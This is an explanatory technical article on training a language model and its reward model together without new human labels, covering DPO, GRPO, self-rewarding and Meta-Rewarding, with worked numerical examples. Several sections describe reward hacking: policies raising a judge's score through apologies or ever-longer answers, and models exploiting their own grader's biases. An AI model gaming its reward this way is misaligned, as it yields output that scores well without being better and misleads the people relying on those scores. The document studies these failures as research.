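# Training a language model and its reward model together without new human labels

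## Why a fixed reward model stops being reliable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the *policy*, on people's judgments of its answers. Training takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers first train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model then gives each of the policy's answers a numerical score.

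A fixed reward model is trained on answers from an early version of the policy, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to update the two models in turn, using data the models generate and no new human labels. This is known as co-adaptation. Some groups retrain a separate reward model during training. Others use self-rewarding training, in which one language model both writes and grades the answers.

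### From human comparisons to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. Second, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. Each judgment gives a *preference pair*, a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. The reward model learns from these pairs. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Third, developers freeze the reward model and train the fine-tuned language model, now called the policy, to earn high scores from it.

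The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores with choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of about 0.69 that people prefer the first. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose. If they chose the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If they chose the second, it is −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, and the update lowers the first score and raises the second. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing,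 and a reward of 1.2 has no meaning without another score to compare it to.

The policy then trains on this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy's starting point. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from settling on a few high-scoring answers. The standard method therefore already assumes that the reward model is accurate only for answers close to those the reference model tends to produce.

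Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for this phase, needs a lot of memory because it holds four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates the expected reward (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Two methods that need less memory have since become common.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which the policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the policy: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, $r$ equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The prompt term cancels when one subtracts one answer's reward from another's, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

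$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and log-ratios of +2 and −1, which means that the policy has made the chosen answer about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The bracket comes to 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.57, and the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training, when policy and reference are identical, it is ln 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the likelihood of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

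DPO in this form uses a fixed set of pairs. Iterative DPO repeats the training on fresh answers from the current policy, so it again needs a scorer to pick the better answers. *Judge* here means any such scorer, either a reward model or a language model prompted to grade.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the other method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, the judge scores them, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four answers scored 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.28, and the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. If the judge overrates every answer to a question by the same amount, the advantages don't change,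 but overrating a particular kind of answer distorts them. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences, so scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give the same advantages as the first example, even if those differences are noise.

### What happens as the policy moves

*Distribution shift* is the growing difference between the answers a reward model was trained on and the answers it has to score. It happens because the reward model is trained on the starting policy's answers, and the policy then changes during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) described the problem early on. Suppose the longer answers in the original comparisons were always better. A reward model could fit that data perfectly with the rule "longer is better", and none of the comparisons would correct it. Training would then push the policy towards longer and longer answers,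 past the point where length helps.

The result is usually called over-optimization or *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward model's score without raising the quality it should measure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score answers highly if they contained an apology. The policy apologized more and more, its rewards rose, and the training run collapsed.

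The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022). Measuring true quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized the policy using only the proxy's scores, while tracking both the proxy and gold scores. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

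The two scores parted. The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where this $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty weight above. In the best-of-n formula the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the policy is back where it started. The formula was more than a description after the fact. Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

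Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score declined later and more gradually. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Surprisingly, the KL penalty stopped the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Under fairly mild assumptions, random noise in the proxy makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one but cannot turn it into a loss. They therefore attribute the downturn mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data.

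Using a gold reward model in place of human labellers leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Even so, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same curve across model sizes and alignment methods, including DPO.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) suggests that collecting more comparisons would not solve the problem for good. In its model, the true gain grows at best like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. This is because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, so they can at most identify the best of those, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution improves only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of about $\log M$ adds risk but no expected gain. In experiments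 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed this curve closely. Over that range, the number of comparisons grows 500-fold but $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only about 40 percent. The theory assumes that the pairs were fixed in advance, so its limit doesn't cover comparisons of answers from the improved policy, and methods that update the judge may be able to exceed it.

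Some judges hold up better than others. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy against a judge built to output accurate probabilities, then checked 25,600 of the policy's answers per run against an answer key. The judge's calibration error, roughly the gap between its probabilities and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge on the same underlying model. The average reward it gave never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. So a frozen judge does not always fail within a run of that length, at least where answers are either right or wrong. Open-ended writing has no answer key, and it is where longer answers and apologies earn higher rewards.

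### Asking people again

The older remedy is to collect new human labels during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* retrained its reward model on new labels 19 times during a run, and found that this mattered for summarization but not for simpler style tasks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a version it called "iterated online RLHF". It noted that RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, so the new comparisons in any such loop cover a narrower range of answers. It partly addressed this by collecting answers from several snapshots of the policy at once.

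*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, states that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the newest chat model's answers. Meta therefore collected human comparisons in weekly batches, 1,418,091 in all, as it trained five successive RLHF versions.

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to $k$ rounds and predicted an extra gold score of $\beta d \log k$, which implies diminishing returns. They assumed, without testing it, that the constants stay the same from round to round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as labeller and much smaller policies and reward models. Over-optimization shrank with each round but never vanished, and for most variants the gains tapered off after the third. Training the reward model on the data from all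 rounds together worked far better than using only the latest batch. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Restarting each time from the original fine-tuned model was safer, though it limited how far the policy could improve. These rounds had correct labels from outside the loop, so a loop that makes its own labels has a harder task.

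Using labels better can reduce the number needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the policy and reward model after every batch of 64 prompts and asked for judgments on the pairs about which the reward model was least certain. With fewer than 20,000 simulated human choices, they matched conventional training on 200,000. They also report that earlier algorithms with continuous updates improve for a while and then drop sharply, so frequent updates to the reward model evidently don't guarantee stability. Their own algorithm avoids the drop by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

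### Language models as judges

The other way to save labour is to have a language model compare the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name and its first systematic test. The judge reads a question and either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. The prompt may also include a reference solution. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

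The same tests exposed biases that matter more once the verdicts become training data. When two nearly equal answers swapped places, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 percent of the time. When the experimenters padded answers by repeating a list in other words, two weaker judges preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9 percent of the time. GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to mathematics problems in 14 of 20 trials, including problems it could solve when asked directly. Giving it a reference solution reduced that to 3. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers, though Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure. These models are long out of date and the rates will have changed, but training a policy against a judge rewards it for exploiting this kind of weakness.

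### The general loop

Co-adaptation without new human labels puts these parts together in a cycle:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The judge scores or compares them.
3. An update such as DPO or GRPO shifts the policy towards the better-scored answers.
4. Some automatic rule labels new pairs, drawn from the policy's recent answers, as training data for the judge. Such labels are *pseudo-labels*.
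5. The judge trains on them.
6. The cycle starts again with the new policy and the new judge.

The first three steps are ordinary RLHF, and steps 4 and 5 replace the labellers. *DeepSeekMath* outlined an early form of this approach. The reward model keeps training on the policy's latest samples, mixed with 10 percent of older data so that it does not forget what it learned.

Methods differ mainly in two choices. The first is whether the policy and the judge share parameters. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses shared parameters, so any update to the policy also changes the judge, and step 5 needs no separate training. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate reward model as the judge and updates it separately. The second choice is the source of the judge's new labels, which may be the model's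 own grades, an assumption that the newer policy's answer beats the older one's, or a program that checks the result. The source matters because when a judge is trained on its own verdicts, its mistakes can become training data.

Even without new human labels, these loops all depend on human information. Each starts from *seed data*, which is either examples that people made or models that already learned from such examples. Yuan and colleagues begin with human-written answers and human rankings, and Shi and colleagues begin with an existing reward model. Even a judge model that works from a prompt alone has usually been trained with RLHF, which is part of why its judgments resemble people's.

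## One model that answers and grades itself

Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, introduced self-rewarding training in January 2024 and tested it on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model. They reasoned that a frozen reward model cannot improve during training, but a judge that shares the policy's parameters might improve as the policy does. They therefore measured the quality of both the answers and the grades.

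### Seed data and the grading prompt

All the human data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with several answers that people wrote and ranked. Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 of these prompts, each with a top-ranked answer, to teach the model to follow instructions.

The model learned to grade from a further 1,630 examples. Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no written assessments, so the researchers had a model write the assessments and used the rankings to filter them. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on the 3,200 instruction examples alone, had it grade the ranked answers, and kept its assessments only where the scores put the answers in the same order as people had. This copy gave so many answers a 4, its most common score, that they also discarded some of those assessments.

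The grading prompt uses an additive scale. An answer earns one point for each of these:

1. It is relevant and gives some information, even if incomplete.
2. It covers a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and is direct, comprehensive and well organized.
5. It fits the question perfectly, reflects expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

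The model first writes a justification of up to 100 words and then gives the total. In one training example, the question is "Who are you?" and the answerer claims to be an enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant. The answer gets only one point, for relevance. No criterion directly measures whether an answer is correct, which matters for mathematics.

The wording of this prompt greatly affects how well the model's grades agree with human rankings. Using the same model, Yuan and colleagues measured 65.1 percent agreement with the additive prompt and 26.6 percent with an older prompt, in which the model picks one of five described levels of quality. They think the additive prompt works better because it breaks the task into smaller questions. The prompt stays the same throughout training, and only the model changes.

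Fine-tuning Llama 2 on both sets of examples produces the "iteration 1" model. The name is slightly misleading because this model has not yet trained on any of its own grades.

### One round of training

Each later round has five steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts. It sees eight examples each time, six from the human-written data and two that it generated earlier. Filters remove prompts that are too similar to existing ones.
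2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. If their scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the result starts the next round with new prompts.

Take an invented prompt: "Why does my wooden door stick in summer, and what can I do about it?" The model might produce and grade these four answers:

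| Answer | Three grades | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blames humidity and suggests sanding the edge | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | none |
| B: blames humidity, explains how to find where the door rubs, then covers hinges, sanding and sealing | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | chosen |
| C: "Wood swells. Plane the edge." | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 | rejected |
| D: same as A, and adds a dehumidifier | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | none |

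Grades vary between attempts. B and D tie at 4 on the first attempt, but averaging the grades across attempts separates them, and B and C become the pair.

The DPO loss on this pair starts at about 0.69. Suppose training raises B's log-probability relative to the reference model by 1.5 and lowers C's by 2.5. With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the scaled difference is 0.1 × (1.5 + 2.5) = 0.4, and the loss falls to −ln σ(0.4), or about 0.51. The model is now more likely to write detailed answers like B to similar questions.

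The loss uses only which of the two answers scored higher. It would treat scores of 4.33 and 4.00 exactly as it treats 4.33 and 2.33, so a small or accidental difference in grades counts as much as a large one. For example, it is hard to see what the model should learn from one pair that Yuan and colleagues printed. Both answers give the same eight tips for taking photos with a smartphone, mostly in the same words. The winning answer has two of the tips in a different order, names some editing apps and adds a closing sentence.

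The first round of self-rewarding produced 3,964 pairs from about 5,000 prompts, and the second produced 6,942 from about 15,000. The share of prompts that yielded a pair fell from roughly 79 to 46 percent. More frequent ties would explain the drop, and ties become more likely as answers become more alike or their scores cluster near the top of the scale.

Training on pairs of better and worse answers improved the model, but training only on its highest-scoring answers produced no measurable improvement. In that test, the researchers skipped DPO and fine-tuned the model on 11,254 of its own answers that it had graded 5 out of 5. The resulting model won 29 percent of comparisons against the model trained on instruction examples alone and lost 30 percent.

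The loop also relied on two outside models. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, had been trained on human comparisons. To decide when to stop each DPO run, Yuan and colleagues saved the model every 200 steps and used Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, to compare its answers on 253 prompts with those of the previous saved version. Neither outside model graded the training pairs, but Claude 2's comparisons determined which version of the policy went on to the next round. Without such a check, a loop might keep training past the best point.

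### What updates the judge

After the first stage, the new training data contains only prompts and answers, with no grading examples, and the DPO loss has no term for the accuracy of the grades. The model's grading changes only through the parameters it shares with answering. When DPO adjusts these parameters to make answer B more likely, it also changes how the model responds to the grading prompt. In the next round, the model might give a terse answer like C a 3 or a 1, and nothing in the training data indicates which grade would be right.

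Why should this side effect be an improvement? Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading is itself a kind of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at grading. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, give a condition for when it happens. Let $L_{\text{ans}}$ be the loss for answering and $L_{\text{judge}}$ a loss that measures how far the model's grades are from those of a reliable outside judge. After a small training step of size $\eta$ on answers alone,

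$$L_{\text{judge}}(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{ans}}) \;\approx\; L_{\text{judge}}(\theta) - \eta\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{judge}}, \nabla L_{\text{ans}} \rangle ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the shared parameters and the angle brackets for the inner product of the two gradients. If the inner product is positive, learning to answer also improves the grades. If it is negative, the grades get worse.

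Suppose a model has only two parameters and its answering gradient is (1, 2). If its judging gradient is (2, 1), the inner product is 2 + 2 = 4, and the answering update also lowers the judge's loss. If the judging gradient is instead (2, −3), the inner product is 2 − 6 = −4, and the same update raises the judge's loss.

Wrong grades can push a model from the first case into the second. They produce misleading preference pairs, and training on those pairs may make the model a worse judge of the next round's answers. Zhu and colleagues prove this only for a single small update on fixed data, so their result explains how a decline can begin but cannot predict how far it will go. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a simpler loop without written grading, in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model.

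### Better answers, slightly better grades

Yuan and colleagues evaluated the model's answers mainly with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. To test the grades, they held back 541 of the grading examples and checked how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

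| | Instruction examples only | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New self-graded pairs | none | none | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Pairwise agreement with people | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Rank correlation with people (Spearman) | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Mean answer length on AlpacaEval (characters) | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

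The win rate doubled in two rounds. The model passed Llama 2-Chat 70B, which had a win rate of 13.87 percent, by iteration 2, and Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 by iteration 3. In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, again with GPT-4 as the evaluator, iteration 3 beat iteration 2 in 47.7 percent of cases and lost in 12.5 percent. All these models are now obsolete, so the result matters as early evidence that the loop could work.

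The gains also shrank with each iteration, from 5.44 points to 5.06 and then 2.53. The last gain came from a fourth iteration that Yuan and colleagues ran later, which reached 22.97 percent, and they expected no further gains from more rounds. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used the original recipe as a baseline for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 19.69 percent, though an unknown part of that score is due to the newer base model.

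Most of the judge's improvement came from data that human rankings had filtered. Adding the 1,630 grading examples raised its agreement with people by 13.6 points, from 65.1 to 78.7 percent, before the model had trained on any of its own grades. The two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3.0 points.

Even those 3.0 points are uncertain. The test had 541 examples, and people had ranked 2.85 answers per prompt on average. It therefore probably contained between 500 and 1,500 pairs, depending on whether each example is a prompt or a single answer. That gives each agreement figure a standard error of between one and two points. The comparison between models is somewhat more precise because every model was tested on the same pairs.

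Measured by rank correlation, more of the improvement came from the loop. The correlation rose by only 0.026 with the grading examples and then by 0.070 over the two rounds of self-rewarding. The share of answers with a perfect score that were also people's favourite rose from 41.5 to 44.3 percent and then fell to 43.2. Together, the results suggest that the judge got somewhat better without new grading data, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure.

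The grading examples, a modest amount of human judgment added at the start, also kept the loop supplied with training data in later rounds. When Yuan and colleagues left them out, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4s. With so many ties and missing scores, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. The answers still improved, but far less than in the main experiment, and the gap widened in the second round.

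### The same recipe on newer models

Zhu and colleagues reran the original recipe on four newer and smaller models, using questions about safety. GPT-5 judged both the answers and the models' own grades. Three of the models improved a little. Qwen-2.5-7B's answer quality rose from 86.6 to 90.1 percent over three rounds, with gains of 2.2, 1.0 and 0.3 points. Llama-3.1-8B's answer quality rose from 89.9 to 92.2 percent, and its grades agreed with GPT-5's 91.1 percent of the time, up from 84.8 percent at the start.

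The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse instead. Its answer quality fell from 88.6 to 45.4 percent, and its grades' agreement with GPT-5's fell from 71.8 to 44.4 percent. Its initial answers were about as good as the other models', so starting with good answers did not prevent the decline. Its initial grades were much less reliable than those of Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the idea that a model's initial grading ability matters most, but a comparison of two models cannot prove it.

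Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the changing judge caused the decline. They deliberately reversed some of Llama-3.1-8B's correct grades, so that only 72.1 percent of its grades agreed with GPT-5. They then compared ordinary self-rewarding with a version that used a frozen judge. Both versions shared the first update, so the bad grades did the same initial damage. Over the next two rounds, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points in ordinary self-rewarding and by 0.1 points with the frozen judge. Most of the later decline therefore came from updating the judge along with the policy, which Yuan and colleagues had hoped would improve the model.

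### Longer answers and weak mathematics

The original results also contain a warning sign, as answers became 2.3 times as long between iterations 1 and 3. The fourth criterion of the grading prompt rewards comprehensive answers, so longer answers may score higher, and each round of DPO then makes them more common. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a later extension of the method, describes the same tendency and counters it by choosing the shorter answer when scores are close.

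Length also makes the win rates harder to interpret. GPT-4 may also score longer answers higher, so part of the rise on AlpacaEval may reflect a bias it shares with the model that grades itself. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length might be a factor, and said that using one language model for training and another for evaluation needs closer study.

The researchers checked the results against human opinion on only 50 prompts. Three of them compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which. By majority vote, later iterations did better against the model trained only on instruction examples, in line with GPT-4's verdicts. This makes it less likely that the gains came purely from GPT-4's preferences. But 50 prompts can show only large differences, and the three judges had worked on the method and may have shared a taste for detailed answers.

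Mathematics and reasoning improved least. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the average for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 between iterations 1 and 3, while the average for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. The final reasoning score was 4.80, lower than the 5.30 scored by the model trained only on instruction examples.

Several standard benchmarks fell over the same two rounds:

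| Benchmark | Iteration 1 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.27 | 57.70 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 57.51 | 53.13 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.48 | 31.86 |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 69.34 | 69.37 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the Open Assistant prompts, which include few such tasks. They also point out that ARC-Challenge compares the probabilities of given options instead of testing written answers, so a drop there may be weak evidence about the skill they were training. That explanation doesn't apply to GSM8K, where the model has to work out a solution. They conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

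The grading method is another likely cause. A solution can be relevant, well organized and written like an expert's, but still contain an error. A judge that gives the whole solution one score out of five has to find that error and weigh it against the solution's strengths.

### Judging one step at a time

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced the overall score with comparisons between individual steps. They first tested both approaches with GPT-4o as the judge. Its agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored complete mathematical solutions and 0.88 when it compared two possible next steps. The step comparisons were also more consistent.

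In their version, the model solves a problem step by step and writes six candidates for each step. It compares each candidate with the other five and scores it by the number of comparisons it wins. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and the model adds the best one to the solution before moving on to the next step. If the best and worst scores are equal, it discards the previous step and tries again from there.

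Suppose the problem is 3(x − 2) = 12. One candidate for the first step is x − 2 = 4, and another is 3x − 2 = 12, which is wrong because the 2 was not multiplied by 3. If the judge ranks these best and worst, the pair isolates the mistake. DPO then trains on the two steps, given the problem and any earlier steps. A pair of complete solutions would spread the training signal over every line where they differ.

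This method needs much more seed data than the original. Zhang and colleagues used 28,889 worked solutions, which OpenAI's o1 model divided into steps. For the grading examples, they trained a separate reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of labels for individual reasoning steps, and used it to find good and bad steps. o1 then compared the steps and explained its verdicts. The researchers kept 4,679 examples on which o1 agreed with the reward model and gave the same verdict with the steps in either order, and held back 500 of them for testing. The training loop used no new labels, but the model had first trained on data prepared with the help of these two strong outside models.

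They trained two mathematical models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and also ran ordinary self-rewarding on each. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model and method | Before training | After seed data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 36.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, single steps | 36.1 | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
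| 72B, whole answers | 48.6 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, single steps | 48.6 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Step-level judging raised the smaller model's score by 4.4 points and the larger model's by 4.7. Ordinary self-rewarding raised the smaller model's score by 1.2 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.3. As in the original experiment, the seed data raised scores more than the loop did, adding 15.2 and 7.3 points before step-level self-rewarding began.

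The averages make the result look more reliable than it is. Two of the six benchmarks come from the AIME and AMC competitions, and the reported percentages imply that they contain only 30 and 40 problems. About four-fifths of the 72B model's average gain comes from solving three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems. On the larger GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, the same model gained 1.1 and 1.0 points. The 7B model's gain of 3.8 points on MATH is better evidence that judging steps helps.

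The policy improved over the three rounds, although the judge didn't. On the 500 test comparisons, the 72B model's accuracy rose from 73.4 to 95.6 percent with the seed data and was still 95.6 percent after the three rounds. The 7B model went from 92.8 to 92.2 percent, a difference of three comparisons. Zhang and colleagues interpret the changes between rounds as a dip followed by a recovery, but the changes are too small to support that. These figures also measure agreement with o1 and the reward model, not with people. At least for mathematics, then, a judge that stays about as good can still support several rounds of improvement.

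On MATH, the 72B model's solutions went from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step became 58 percent longer. Multiplying the two averages suggests that complete solutions grew by only about 4 percent. Zhang and colleagues link the longer steps partly to the model's preferences as a judge. Because the judge compared single steps, it could favour long ones without making the whole solution much longer.

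## Later changes to self-rewarding training

Ordinary self-rewarding trains a model to give better answers, and its grading changes only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* treats this as the method's main weakness. If the grades don't improve, the answers may soon stop improving too, or the model may learn to exploit its own judge. Meta-Rewarding trains the grading too, again using labels from the model.

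Other research groups did not train the model to grade answers. DICE replaces written grades with a reward calculated from the model's own probabilities, and CREAM weakens the training labels when successive versions of the model rank answers differently. Temporal Self-Rewarding changes where the answers in each pair come from.

### Meta-Rewarding trains the judge too

The researchers, from Meta, the University of California, Berkeley and New York University, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. They fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples and then ran four iterations with 5,000 prompts each. One iteration works like this:

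1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. It grades every answer eleven times on the same five-point scale as before. The average becomes the answer's score.
3. The scores, together with a rule about length, pick a chosen and a rejected answer.
4. For each prompt, the answer whose eleven scores vary most goes on to the next step, because the judge is least certain about it.
5. The same model now acts as *meta-judge*. It reads two judgements of that answer, each a written justification with a score, and decides which one applies the grading criteria more accurately. It repeats this for every pair of judgements, in both orders.
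6. The best and worst judgements form a second preference pair.
7. DPO trains the model on both kinds of pair.

Eleven judgements make 55 pairs, so the meta-judge may need 110 comparisons for a single prompt.

Because judges can favour one position over the other, the researchers also give a win less weight if it comes from the position that wins more often:

$$\omega_1 = \frac{\text{wins}_{2\text{nd}}}{\text{wins}_{1\text{st}} + \text{wins}_{2\text{nd}}}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{\text{wins}_{1\text{st}}}{\text{wins}_{1\text{st}} + \text{wins}_{2\text{nd}}}.$$

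Suppose the first-placed judgement wins 60 percent of all comparisons. A win from first place then counts 0.4 and a win from second place counts 0.6, so a judgement that beats its rival from both positions earns 1.0. If each judgement wins only when placed first, they tie at 0.4.

These weighted wins determine a rating for each judgement, much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If $B_{mn}$ is the weighted total of judgement $m$'s wins over judgement $n$, the ratings $\varepsilon$ are the values that maximize

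$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n).$$

The researchers use the Bradley–Terry model again, this time to rate judgements instead of answers. A judgement rated one point above another should beat it about 73 percent of the time. They pair the highest-rated judgement, as the chosen one, with the lowest-rated, as the rejected one. They discard the pair if the chosen judgement is too long, because the meta-judge also tends to favour longer ones.

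### Choosing the shorter of two good answers

In the original experiments, answers more than doubled in length over two rounds. Meta-Rewarding counters this when it picks the answer pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores among the answers to one prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. The rule has two parts:

- The chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}$.
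- The rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$.

The four answers about the sticking door have average scores of 4.33 for B, 3.67 for D, 3.33 for A and 2.33 for C. With $\rho = 0.4$, the first threshold is 0.6 × 4.33 + 0.4 × 2.33, or 3.53. B and D score above it, and D becomes the chosen answer because it is shorter. The second threshold is 3.13, and only C scores below it, so C is still the rejected answer. A longer answer with a score of 3.0 would have been rejected instead.

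With $\rho = 0$, the rule picks the answers with the highest and lowest scores, as in the original method. Larger values allow a smaller difference in score so that the pairs don't teach the model to write longer answers. In the last iteration of Meta-Rewarding, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.4 shortened the average answer from 2,212 to 2,003 characters.

### Better answers without a lasting gain in grading

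The table compares Meta-Rewarding with ordinary self-rewarding from the same starting point. The length-controlled win rate is the AlpacaEval 2 score corrected for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers. "Start" is the model after training on the grading examples.

| | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
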